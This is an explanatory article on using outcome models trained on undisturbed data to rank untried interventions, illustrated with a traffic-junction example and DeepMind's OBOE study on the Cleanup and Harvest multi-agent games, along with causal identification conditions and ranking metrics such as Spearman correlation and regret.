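# Ranking Untried Interventions with Learned Predictors of Agent Returns

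## What is being predicted, and what makes an option new?

Ranking untried interventions means ordering possible changes to a system from most to least beneficial before anyone has made them. Planners and doctors do this constantly, mostly by judgement and sometimes with a simulator. Another way is to train a machine learning model on records of the system running normally, so that it learns how well things tend to go in different situations. An analyst then describes to it the situations the proposed changes would create and compares its predictions. This requires no experiments, but the model may have to make predictions about situations that appear nowhere in its data.

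### A town and its junctions

Suppose a town has several years of traffic records from eighty junctions, showing where each vehicle was and how long it waited. One junction has bad queues, and the council is considering retimed lights, an extra turning lane, a mini-roundabout and a full roundabout. The town has never had a roundabout of either size. Building all four to compare them would be impractical. Simulating them requires a detailed traffic model, whose assumptions may fail when something unforeseen appears, such as electric scooters. *Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020), the DeepMind study that posed this problem for agent returns, notes this weakness and opens with a similar junction.

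The drivers are the agents here, and each receives a reward of −1 for every second of waiting. A driver's *return* is the total reward over an episode (one trip through the junction) or from a given moment to the episode's end. A driver who waits 50 seconds has a return of −50; after the first 20 seconds, the remaining return is −30. Some researchers also discount later rewards, so that a delay now counts for more than a delay later. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq et al., 2025) does this, with the traffic-light controller as the agent. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. For example, a driver might pull out whenever the gap in oncoming traffic exceeds five seconds.

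An *outcome model* is a learned function that predicts an outcome, such as an agent's return, from a description of a situation or an option. The town's model takes a junction's layout and the vehicles around it, and predicts each driver's expected return. Its training data come from the *baseline environment*, the junctions as they normally run. An *intervention* is a deliberate change imposed from outside. The council removing the traffic lights is an intervention, but the lights changing from red to green is part of the junction's normal running. The junction after an intervention is the *modified environment*. The four layouts are *candidates*, and so is the *do-nothing option* of leaving the junction alone, which belongs on every list of candidates because all the proposed changes might make things worse.

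To score the roundabout, an analyst takes a description of the junction at some moment, edits the layout to include the roundabout, runs the model on the edited description, and adds up the predicted returns. The analyst repeats this over many moments for each of the five candidates, then ranks them by their totals. The model outputs a number for a roundabout just as it does for a turning lane, and nothing in the procedure checks whether it has any basis for either prediction.

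Whether a prediction has a basis depends first on the *support* of the training data, the set of situations or options that the data can contain. For discrete quantities, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines the support as the combinations of values that have positive probability. For continuous quantities, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) counts a point as inside the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability. A value can therefore be inside the support without appearing in the records. If the records include flows of 990 and 1,010 vehicles an hour but never exactly 1,000, then 1,000 is still inside the support, and predicting for it is routine. The roundabout is outside the support, and prediction for any such situation or option is called *extrapolation*.

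### Three questions behind the word "counterfactual"

Researchers often describe predictions for untried options as counterfactual. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for forecasts about policies that nobody has yet implemented, and gives as an example Daniel McFadden's 1974 prediction of demand for BART, then a new rapid transit system in the San Francisco Bay Area. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word more narrowly. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels, which he labels seeing, doing and imagining.

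Questions about seeing concern what usually goes with what, such as how long drivers wait at junctions that have a turning lane. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given that x is observed. Questions about doing concern what would follow from an action, such as the council building a turning lane at this junction. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks a value that somebody imposes. Questions about imagining concern how a particular past case would have gone under different conditions, such as whether an ambulance that got stuck last Tuesday would have got through if the lane had been there. Pearl writes this as P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability of y had x been the case, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

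If the options in the records were not assigned at random, the outcomes recorded for an option can differ from the outcomes that choosing it would cause. For example, engineers tend to add turning lanes where crashes are already frequent, so the lanes can look dangerous in the records even if they prevent crashes.

Park and Lee describe a clinic in which the two questions give opposite rankings. Each patient's age is represented by a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth (u of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if u is below 0.4. On treatment 1 the threshold is lower, at 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4 and is set to 0.1 here.

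- **Seeing.** Nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, since all of them were too old. Of those who received treatment 1, the share that recovered is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Treatment 1 looks better.
- **Doing.** Give everyone treatment 0 and 40% recover. Give everyone treatment 1 and 30% do. Treatment 0 is better.
- **Imagining.** Take a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover, so that u lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Treatment 0 would have worked if u was below 0.4, which is a one-in-five chance.

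A model that learned the clinic's records perfectly but didn't have the patients' ages would rank the treatments wrongly, and more records of the same kind would not help.

Ranking candidates requires answering the second question, because the council is choosing for future drivers and doesn't need to know what would have happened to last Tuesday's ambulance. The council may also want to use what it knows about this particular junction. The second level allows for that, and Pearl writes it as P(y | do(x), z), where z is the known circumstances. An answer to the first question is not enough to answer the second. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data alone do not determine such answers, so a ranking also has to rest on assumptions.

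### Degrees of novelty

An untried option may contain very little that is new to the model. In the mildest case, it leads to a familiar state in an unusual way. For example, a police officer waving cars through by hand can leave exactly the same queue as an ordinary Friday. If the state description includes everything about the queue that affects what happens next, the model's usual prediction still applies.

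New combinations of familiar parts are further from the recorded data. The records may include junctions with bus lanes and junctions on steep hills, but no bus lane on a hill. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with friction and gravity in a simulated world. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that occurred in training, but never together, so the training data contain no evidence of how the two interact. Similarly, a predictor trained on the junction records could miss the effect of buses pulling away slowly uphill.

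Setting friction to 0.2 or 1.1 takes the test outside the observed range. The equivalent for the town would be a layout that brings 2,400 vehicles an hour to a junction when no recorded flow exceeds 1,800.

A new type of object raises a different difficulty, because the analyst may be unable to describe it to the model. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) distinguishes new types of object from new instances of a known type. The town's eighty-first set of traffic lights would be a new instance, while its first roundabout would be a new type. If the field for junction type allows only "lights", "stop sign" and "priority road", the analyst has no correct value to enter for the roundabout.

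An option can also be new because it changes the rules. The objects stay the same but interact differently, as when the council lets drivers turn on a red light. Molineaux and colleagues distinguish changes to an environment's dynamics from changes to the process that generates its starting scenarios. They illustrate this with Cart-Pole, a standard control exercise with a pole balanced on a moving cart, to which they add sliding blocks. Doubling the blocks' initial speed changes the starting scenarios, while limiting the total force each agent can use to push the cart changes the dynamics.

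These steps may be roughly in order of difficulty. Kirk and colleagues judge values inside an observed range easiest, followed by unseen combinations that involve categories, then values beyond the range, and finally entirely new categories. But their ordering concerns how well trained policies perform, not how well outcome models predict, and it leaves out changes of rules. Molineaux and colleagues formalise eight categories of change, from objects and agents to goals and events, and note that each can produce easy and hard cases. For example, a new rule that applies only at four in the morning hardly matters to a ranking by average delay.

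Novelty also depends on whose experience an option is compared with. *NovelGym* (2024), a software environment for testing agents, treats novelty as relative to the agent, so what is new to one agent may be familiar or irrelevant to another. In a ranking, options are compared with the outcome model's training data. If records from a neighbouring town with many roundabouts are added to that data, a roundabout is no longer new to the model, even though this town's drivers have never used one.

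### Two kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Taschin and colleagues give the example of a traffic signal controller that was trained at a junction where most traffic runs north–south and does worse where most traffic runs east–west. They also tested MetaLight, a method designed for this problem that adapts a controller to new traffic using a small amount of extra data, and found errors of up to 22% under some conditions.

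The shift can be in which situations occur (*covariate shift*) or in how outcomes depend on them (*concept shift*). If a new housing estate makes long queues more common at a junction, but a queue of twelve cars still takes the same time to clear, this is covariate shift, because P(x) has changed and P(y | x) has not. If a concert has just ended, the same twelve-car queue takes far longer to clear because hundreds more cars are on their way. This is concept shift, because P(y | x) has changed. It arises because the description of the junction leaves out the approaching cars. If the description included them, the concert would be another case of covariate shift, so the label depends partly on the model's input.

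Andrews and colleagues tested models on one task, predicting the sure sum of money that people consider as good as a given lottery, across 44 groups of experimental subjects. When trained and tested within one group, flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic models for most groups. They were less dependable when applied to a new group. The error there, as a multiple of the best achievable, ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The gap nearly disappeared when the comparison used only groups that had seen the same lotteries, so the flexible methods seem to have had trouble with unfamiliar lotteries rather than unfamiliar people. This is only one task, but the town's candidates are unfamiliar by design, so a low error on ordinary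 traffic is weak evidence that a model will predict well for roundabouts.

Outside the support of the training data, the distinction is undefined. Chen and Xia show that the training data determine P(y | x) only on their own support. Any delay at a roundabout would be consistent with the town's records, so the records contain no relation from which the true delay could depart. Chen and Xia instead pair new situations mostly with nearby old ones and measure how much the outcomes differ. This gives a usable definition, but it requires outcomes from the new situations, which the town will have only after it builds the roundabout.

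### Scoring a ranking

There are two common ways to score a ranking once the outcomes are known. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) used both in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to judge methods for picking the best of many trained policies without running them. They point out that picking well does not require accurate values, as long as the order is right or the chosen policy is close to the best.

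*Spearman correlation* measures agreement between two orderings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Rank the candidates by true outcome and again by predicted outcome, then take the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks.

*Regret* is the true outcome of the best candidate minus the true outcome of the one chosen. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it this way, and its chosen candidate is the one with the highest predicted score.

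The table shows the average return per driver at the junction under each candidate and the predictions of two outcome models, with ranks in brackets. All figures are invented.

| Candidate | True return | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full roundabout | −30 (1) | −38 (2) | −35 (1) |
| Mini-roundabout | −45 (2) | −33 (1) | −55 (5) |
| Turning lane | −48 (3) | −44 (3) | −49 (4) |
| Retimed lights | −52 (4) | −50 (4) | −46 (3) |
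| Do nothing | −60 (5) | −58 (5) | −41 (2) |

Model A swaps the top two candidates and ranks the rest correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Model B correctly ranks the roundabout first but misplaces the other four candidates. Its squared differences are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

Model B is better by regret, however, with a regret of zero. A council that follows model A builds the mini-roundabout and gets −45 when it could have had −30, a regret of 15 seconds per driver. Choosing a layout at random would give −47 on average, a regret of 17, so model A's nearly perfect ordering improves on chance by only 2 seconds per driver. Model A has the higher regret even though its average error is smaller, at 5.6 seconds against 8.2 for model B. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) gives a similar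 example, in which a ranking with a Spearman correlation of −0.02 is more useful for choosing an option than one with a correlation of 0.76.

Regret has a weakness too, because it depends on a single choice. Model B's top choice may have been luck, and its other four predictions give little reason to trust it at the next junction. Regret also depends on how far apart the candidates are. If all five layouts were within a second of each other, any choice would have low regret, regardless of how good the model was.

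A council that can try more than one layout can use a milder measure, regret@k, which Paine and colleagues define as the gap between the best candidate overall and the best among the k that the model ranks highest. Model A's two highest-ranked layouts include the full roundabout, so its regret@2 is zero. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test how well language models predict the results of AI experiments. They report regret@3 alongside Spearman correlation because a good overall ranking does not guarantee that the few best candidates are near the top.

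## Can a predictor trained only on undisturbed games choose good changes to them?

Researchers can check a ranking of untried changes in a simulated game by making each change, letting the game play on, and seeing which was best. Kramár and colleagues tested their method, OBOE (Optimize By Observational Extrapolation), this way in April 2020. Its neural networks learned from recordings of ordinary games, then chose among changes that nobody had made in those games. On average, their choices were 56% as effective as those of a benchmark that could try each change in the game itself. The networks came close to the benchmark when moving players or waste, but did little better than chance when placing new walls.

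### Two games about apples

Both games take place on a grid, with five players and 1,000 time steps per episode. The players are neural networks that learned by trial and error to collect apples for reward.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field on one side of the map, and waste builds up at a constant rate in an aquifer on the other. Apples appear more slowly as waste increases, and stop appearing above a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level. Players can clear waste with a beam, but a player who is cleaning is not collecting apples, so each does better if the others clean. Standard training doesn't produce players that handle this dilemma sensibly, so Kramár and colleagues trained a "prosocial" type, with a bonus for each unit of waste it cleaned, and an "antisocial" type, with an equal penalty, and mixed the two in four proportions.

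In *Harvest*, the apples are in rooms at the corners of the map, and they regrow only if other apples remain nearby. A player who takes every apple in a patch gains now, but no more will grow there. Players can defend a room with a beam that takes 30 points from its target. Every episode has a newly generated map, with rooms of different sizes and different walls.

The interventions come partway through an episode. At step 325 of Cleanup, the options are to move one of the five players to one of seven fixed places, to shift all the waste in one of five ways (up, down, left, right or towards the middle), or to shift the apples similarly. At step 30 of Harvest, the options are to add a wall in one of 15 randomly generated places, or to remove one of 15 randomly generated stretches of existing wall. Doing nothing is always an option too, which makes 36 candidates for moving players, 6 for moving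 waste and 16 for each kind of wall change.

Kramár and colleagues judged the results by two measures. The *collective return* is the sum of the five players' returns. The *Gini index* measures inequality between them:

G = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| / (2k²R̄),

where R<sub>i</sub> is player i's return, k is the number of players and R̄ is their average return. It is 0 if all players have the same return, and 0.8 if one of five players has everything. In undisturbed games the collective return averaged 1,570 in Cleanup and 585 in Harvest, and the Gini index averaged 0.197 and 0.314.

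### From recordings to a choice

A network learned from about 200,000 undisturbed episodes of each game to predict how much reward each player would collect from a given time step until the end. Its input was the state of the game at that step, which included the time step, the contents of the map, and each player's position and last action. In Cleanup, the state also included each player's type, so the network did not have to infer from behaviour who was likely to clean.

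OBOE scores a change much as the town's analyst would, by running the network on an edited snapshot of the state. It adds each player's predicted future return to what that player has already collected, then combines the totals into the chosen measure:

Q̂(s, a) = M(C<sub>1</sub> + R̂<sub>1</sub>(s′<sub>a</sub>), …, C<sub>k</sub> + R̂<sub>k</sub>(s′<sub>a</sub>)).

Here, s is the snapshot, s′<sub>a</sub> is the snapshot after edit a, C<sub>i</sub> is what player i has collected so far, R̂<sub>i</sub> is the prediction for the rest of the episode, and M is the collective return or the Gini index. OBOE picks the edit with the best value of Q̂.

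The table works through an invented example with three players. Each player's entry is the reward so far plus the predicted remainder.

| Edit | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Collective return | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 + 150 | 40 + 110 | 10 + 40 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Move the waste down | 50 + 190 | 40 + 130 | 10 + 30 | 450 | 0.30 |
| Move player 3 | 50 + 110 | 40 + 90 | 10 + 80 | 380 | 0.12 |

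A planner moves the waste to get the most apples, or player 3 to get the most equality. A planner who wants the group to do as badly as possible also moves player 3. Finding this change requires no new data or training, only a search of the same predictions for the lowest value instead of the highest. Kramár and colleagues tested maximizing and minimizing each measure.

The method can misjudge inequality even when its predicted returns are right on average, because the Gini index isn't a simple sum. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players gets 200 points and which gets nothing. A perfect predictor of average returns predicts 100 points for each player, which makes the Gini index 0, but the index is 0.5 in every actual game. Kramár and colleagues note this bias but don't correct it.

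They tried three types of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the state as one long list of numbers. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes the map much as it would an image. A Relational Forward Model (RFM) treats players and map squares as points in a graph, with links from every point to each player.

### The benchmark and the choice of tasks

Five types of intervention, two measures and two directions make 20 tasks. Some of these might be impossible, for example if no available edit affects inequality. To find out, Kramár and colleagues made every candidate edit in the actual game, using 1,000 episodes of Cleanup and 5,000 of Harvest. They played each edited game to the end five times, with different random draws for the players' actions.

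These runs also provided the benchmark, which selects the edit with the best average over four of the five completions and scores it on the fifth. If the same runs were used for both steps, a lucky run could get an edit selected and also inflate its score.

A task stayed in the study only if the benchmark did significantly better than both picking an edit at random and always making the same edit. In Harvest, the fixed edit could only be doing nothing, because wall positions differed from map to map. All four tasks that involved moving apples failed because even the benchmark had no significant effect. One more task failed against random choice, and four failed against the fixed edit. For example, always shifting the waste the same way raised the collective return in Cleanup by 29.1, while the benchmark's case-by-case choices raised it by 23.6.

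That left 11 tasks, four in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Both remaining Cleanup tasks about collective return involve lowering it, so Cleanup provides no evidence of how well the networks can raise it.

The score for each task is

effectiveness = (M<sub>network</sub> − M<sub>random</sub>) / (M<sub>benchmark</sub> − M<sub>random</sub>),

where each M is the average result of that way of choosing. Random choice scores 0% and the benchmark scores 100%. If the benchmark always found the truly best edit, effectiveness would equal one minus the network's regret as a fraction of the regret from choosing at random.

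### What the networks achieved

The table gives the average effect of each approach compared with leaving the game alone. The first task in each row's description shows which way the chooser was trying to push the measure.

| Intervention and aim | Random | MLP | RFM | CNN | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | | | | | |
| Move players, lower collective return | −4.5 | −60.6 | −96.7 | −95.0 | −71.8 |
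| Move players, lower Gini | 0.0026 | −0.0002 | −0.0034 | −0.0050 | −0.0039 |
| Move players, raise Gini | 0.0026 | 0.0198 | 0.0464 | 0.0485 | 0.0481 |
| Move waste, lower collective return | 6.8 | −8.5 | −7.8 | −19.8 | −14.1 |
| **Harvest** | | | | | |
| Add wall, lower collective return | −1.5 | −12.1 | −26.0 | −26.3 | −99.1 |
| Add wall, raise collective return | −1.5 | 6.5 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 71.2 |
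| Add wall, lower Gini | 0.0152 | 0.0156 | 0.0028 | 0.0185 | −0.0219 |
| Add wall, raise Gini | 0.0152 | 0.0240 | 0.0433 | 0.0262 | 0.0993 |
| Remove wall, raise collective return | 12.9 | 31.2 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| Remove wall, lower Gini | −0.0007 | −0.0138 | −0.0054 | −0.0032 | −0.0093 |
| Remove wall, raise Gini | −0.0007 | −0.0025 | 0.0041 | −0.0036 | 0.0092 |

Some of these effects are large. Moving a single player, as the CNN chose, raised inequality in Cleanup by about a quarter of its usual level. Removing the walls that the RFM chose raised the collective return in Harvest by 44 points, or nearly 8%. The RFM beat random choice on all 11 tasks, while the MLP and the CNN each did worse than random on two.

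The headline figure of 56% is the average effectiveness over all tasks and networks. The networks were about as effective on harmful tasks as on helpful ones. If lower collective return and higher inequality both count as harm, the average effectiveness implied by the table is 54% on the six harmful tasks and 58% on the five helpful ones.

Effectiveness is measured relative to random choice, so a choice can have a positive score and still be worse than doing nothing. In Harvest, adding a random wall raises the Gini index by 0.0152. When the aim was to lower the index, the RFM's walls raised it by 0.0028, which counts as 33% effectiveness. All three networks' choices increased inequality on this task, while doing nothing, which was one of the options, would have left it unchanged.

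### Why were new walls so much harder?

Kramár and colleagues don't give effectiveness separately for each type of intervention. Applying their formula to the results above gives these averages, which do not appear in the study itself:

| Type of intervention | Tasks | MLP | RFM | CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving players or waste (Cleanup) | 4 | 59% | 99% | 120% | 93% |
| Removing walls (Harvest) | 3 | 69% | 77% | 39% | 62% |
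| Adding walls (Harvest) | 4 | 8% | 28% | 8% | 15% |
| All tasks | 11 | 43% | 67% | 57% | 56% |

This order fits how unfamiliar the edited games were. Kramár and colleagues note that the interventions fall outside the training data to varying degrees, and that free-floating walls never occur there. The network's input can still describe a wall standing alone in the middle of the map. Missing walls do occur in the training data, because the program that generates Harvest maps leaves about 30% of rooms with no walls, and some of the remaining rooms have walls with scattered holes. A room that has lost a stretch of wall therefore resembles rooms in the recordings.

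The pattern doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the failures, because Cleanup and Harvest are different games and the edits come at different times. By step 325 of Cleanup, almost a third of the episode is over and the rewards so far are known exactly, whereas at step 30 of Harvest nearly everything still has to be predicted.

Comparing the two kinds of wall change avoids these problems, since they share a game and a time step. But the possible effects differ in size. When the aim was to raise collective return, the benchmark beat random choice by 73 points with added walls and by 25 with removed ones, so the same gain in points is a much smaller share of the benchmark's advantage when adding walls. There are also few tasks to compare. Averaged over the networks, the three wall-removal tasks scored 106%, 79% and 0%, so one or two more measures could easily have changed their 62% average.

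The players may also be part of the difficulty. Like the network, they learned in games without free-floating walls, so they may behave oddly around one. A network that correctly predicted the wall's effect on apples could still fail to predict what the players would do next.

Accuracy on undisturbed games was a poor guide to which network would choose the best changes. On undisturbed Harvest episodes, the CNN had the lowest mean squared error, at 1,205, followed by the RFM at 1,291 and the MLP at 1,485. But the RFM was over three times as effective as the CNN at adding walls, and the CNN came last over all seven Harvest tasks, so a team choosing a network by its error on undisturbed Harvest games would have picked the wrong one. In Cleanup, the CNN had the lowest error and also made the best choices, but its error was less than 4% below the MLP's (748 against 775), while it was twice as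 effective. Kramár and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the three architectures from so few games.

### How a prediction can beat a simulation

In eight of the 33 combinations of task and network, the network did better than the benchmark, even though the benchmark had access to the real game. This can happen because the players act partly at random, so the same edit can turn out well in one run and badly in the next, and the benchmark's choice is based on only four runs of each edit.

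Suppose one edit is truly 20 points better than another, and results for each edit vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100. If each edit is run four times, its average has a standard error of 50, and the worse edit will come out ahead about 39% of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 135 runs of each edit. With 36 candidates, it is also much more likely that some mediocre edit will have a lucky average.

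A network trained on 200,000 episodes has averaged out much of this luck by learning from many similar situations, but it may have systematic errors instead. If it predicts a difference of 10 points between two edits when the true difference is 20, it still picks the right edit every time. This advantage disappears when the errors differ from edit to edit, as they probably do for unfamiliar walls. None of the networks beat the benchmark on any of the four tasks that involved adding walls.

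A simulator given more computation would beat the benchmark, so 93% effectiveness doesn't mean 93% of the best possible result. Kramár and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a network quickly picking out promising edits and a computationally intensive simulator testing those.

### How far the result reaches

The players' policies stayed fixed throughout, so they could react to a new wall but could not learn a better way of playing around it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In another DeepMind study, *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (2021), Bakker, Everett and colleagues instead changed the layout and rules of a supply-chain game and trained players for a billion steps to see what behaviour would emerge. This captures adaptation but takes far more computation per candidate, and they left the automatic selection of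 changes for later work.

OBOE also made only one edit per episode, at a fixed time. It could in principle intervene repeatedly, but each later edit would start from a state that earlier edits had already made unusual. The study covers two games, and it used a simulator to discard tasks where choosing case by case offered little gain. A council with no simulator couldn't do this, and might apply its model to a problem where every option is equally good or a simple rule works just as well.

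The results also give little evidence about the full ranking, because they cover only how well the top choice did. They don't show whether the second choice was better than the tenth. They also include each measure only for the task that targeted it, so it is unclear whether inequality rose or fell when the RFM removed walls to raise the collective return. A planner would usually want to know the effect on inequality as well.

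Kramár and colleagues argue that the method works because the recordings can reveal causal effects if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. This condition was only approximately met here, because the players' networks had an internal memory that the state left out.

### Related work since 2020

No later study appears to have extended OBOE directly, but several have addressed related problems. In the closest, *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained models of simulated networks in which each agent's state affects its neighbours, such as oscillators that synchronise with one another. The candidate interventions were edits to the network, such as adding or removing a link. The models predict the next state and use that prediction as input for the following step, whereas OBOE predicts the final outcome directly.

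An ensemble of such models recovered about 99% of the possible improvement over random choice in the oscillator networks. In chaotic systems, the candidates differed so little that there was almost no improvement to recover. The 99% isn't directly comparable with OBOE's 56%. The training networks included random graphs, in which any link may be present or absent, so removing a link can easily produce a network like those in training. These edits are therefore more like removing a wall in Harvest than adding one.

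Nguyen and Nguyen also tested a planner that picks the edit whose consequences the model can predict most accurately. With a simplified oscillator model, this planner had a regret of 0.173, almost twice the 0.090 from choosing at random. Picking the edit with the best predicted outcome gave a regret of 0.019.

Other researchers rank environments to find where an agent will fail. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the log of an agent's training, then used it to predict how the agent would do in untried situations, such as new parking layouts or roads with sharper bends. With the same number of simulator runs for checking, their best combinations of model and search method found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best alternatives in three test environments. The model also ranked likely failures better than competing methods on five sets of situations outside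 the training range. The training log already covered many different configurations, unlike OBOE's recordings of Cleanup, which has a single map. An earlier system, *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), first predicts where an agent will spend its time in a candidate layout, then how well it will do.

Games in which agents sometimes act at random may be better training data than undisturbed games, even when nobody can test the interventions themselves. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) had expert agents take random actions some of the time while generating the data. Models trained on data with more random actions better predicted what would happen under different policies, with errors up to a hundred times smaller when the new policies were adversarial. A town could similarly vary its traffic-light timings slightly,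 which is far cheaper than building a roundabout but would not show how drivers behave on one.

A related approach has worked with people. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* trained neural networks to imitate human players in a game about sharing a common resource. The researchers used these simulated players to predict how different allocation schemes would affect total gains, equality and how many people stayed included, and to develop a new scheme. This scheme sustained exchange in new groups of human players.

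## When does a pattern in undisturbed data reveal the effect of an intervention?

OBOE's networks learned what usually follows a given state of the game, not what would follow if someone edited the game to create that state. The two can differ, but under certain conditions they are equal. The effect of the edit is then *identified*, meaning that the data and assumptions allow only one answer. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define an effect as identified if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same effect.

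### When observing a state is as good as imposing it

Let S be the recorded state at some moment and R the return from then on. Suppose that R depends only on S and on later chance events U, such as the players' random moves. Then R = g(S, U), where the function g stands for the rules of the game and the players' policies. In the recordings, the expected return after a state s is

E[R | S = s] = E[g(s, U) | S = s] = E[g(s, U)].

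The last step holds because the later luck is independent of the state. If someone imposes s and the game then carries on as usual, the return is again g(s, U), so

E[R | do(S = s)] = E[g(s, U)] = E[R | S = s].

A model that has learned the expected return after s in the baseline environment has therefore also learned the effect of imposing s. Kramár and colleagues rely on this argument for OBOE.

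The argument requires three conditions. *Full state* means that S includes everything from the past that affects the future. *Unchanged mechanisms* means that g and the distribution of U stay the same after the intervention. *Coverage* means that s is inside the support, since otherwise the recordings cannot show what follows it.

### How each condition fails

OBOE lacked a full state because the recordings left out the players' memory. An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. In a game like Harvest, half the players remember being hit by a beam at the north room and tend to avoid the room, so nine in ten of the players recorded in its doorway have no such memory. A player without the memory goes in and collects 20 apples, while a player with it leaves and collects 5.

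In the recordings, players in the doorway go on to collect 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 apples on average. If a planner moves a randomly chosen player there, the expected number is only 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5. If players who are left alone collect 15 on average, the recordings make the move look helpful, but it lowers the expected number by 2.5.

The memory is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the state and what happens later. Cleanup could have had a similar problem if the recordings had left out each player's type. Prosocial players presumably spend more time near the waste, so a model might have predicted that any player moved there would start cleaning.

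Recording the confounder can solve the problem. Suppose half of a region's junctions are dangerous, and engineers have built turning lanes at 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. The invented figures below are crashes per year.

| Junctions | With lane | Without lane |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 10 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 |
| Average in the records | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Average if all junctions had the same option | 4.5 | 6 |

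The lanes look harmful in the records because most of them are at dangerous junctions. The last row corrects for this by giving each kind of junction its share of the whole region:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z),

where x is the option and z is the kind of junction. This is the *back-door adjustment*, and it works only if z accounts for all the confounding and both options occur at each value of z. If the engineers had built lanes at every dangerous junction, there would be no figure of 10 to put in the table. For the same reason, recording patients' ages would not have been enough in Park and Lee's clinic, where no younger patient received treatment 0.

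Mechanisms can change even when the edited state is familiar. After a police officer waves cars through, the remaining queue can be an ordinary one. But if the officer stays, drivers may leave larger gaps and take longer to clear, which changes g even though the snapshot of the queue is the same as usual.

Coverage fails for the town's first roundabout, so any prediction for it depends on assumptions about how the relationship continues outside the data.

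### Records can look complete when they are not

Checking that records have the *Markov property* is not enough to establish the full-state condition. Records have this property when the past doesn't help predict what comes next once the current state and action are known, but they can still fail to show what each action causes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of this in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and the state is either 0 or 1.

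In the records, both actions appear equally good in both states, with a discounted long-run value of 9. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, the action that matches the state is actually worth 8.2 and the other is worth 7.56. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee derive a policy from the records that always takes the non-matching action, and the rewards implied by their figures make this policy worth only 1.8. Kramár and colleagues' argument therefore requires the Markov property to hold for the environment and its players, with nothing hidden, and not merely for the recordings.

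Predictions for the do-nothing option can be wrong too. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk-based decision making* that a patient may appear to be at low risk because similar patients in the past received a treatment that lowered their risk. If doctors withhold that treatment because the predicted risk is low, the patient's actual risk will be higher than predicted.

Luijken and colleagues recommend stating exactly which treatments a prediction assumes. For a woman in labour, "vaginal delivery" could mean that she has no caesarean whatever happens, or that she has one if doctors would normally perform it, and the risks of the two may differ. Similarly, a council that considers leaving a junction alone should say whether it will keep sending a traffic warden on busy days.

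### The same records, opposite rankings

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a short proof that data alone do not identify an intervention's effect. If some people in the records did not receive an option, the records don't show how they would have fared with it. Two causal models can therefore fit the records equally well but differ on these unseen outcomes, and they will then predict different results from giving everyone the option.

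*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For almost all causal models, complete observational data do not settle questions about the effects of interventions, and complete knowledge of those effects does not settle counterfactual questions about what would have happened otherwise. The theorem is compatible with the derivation for the full-state case because that derivation relies on assumptions as well as data.

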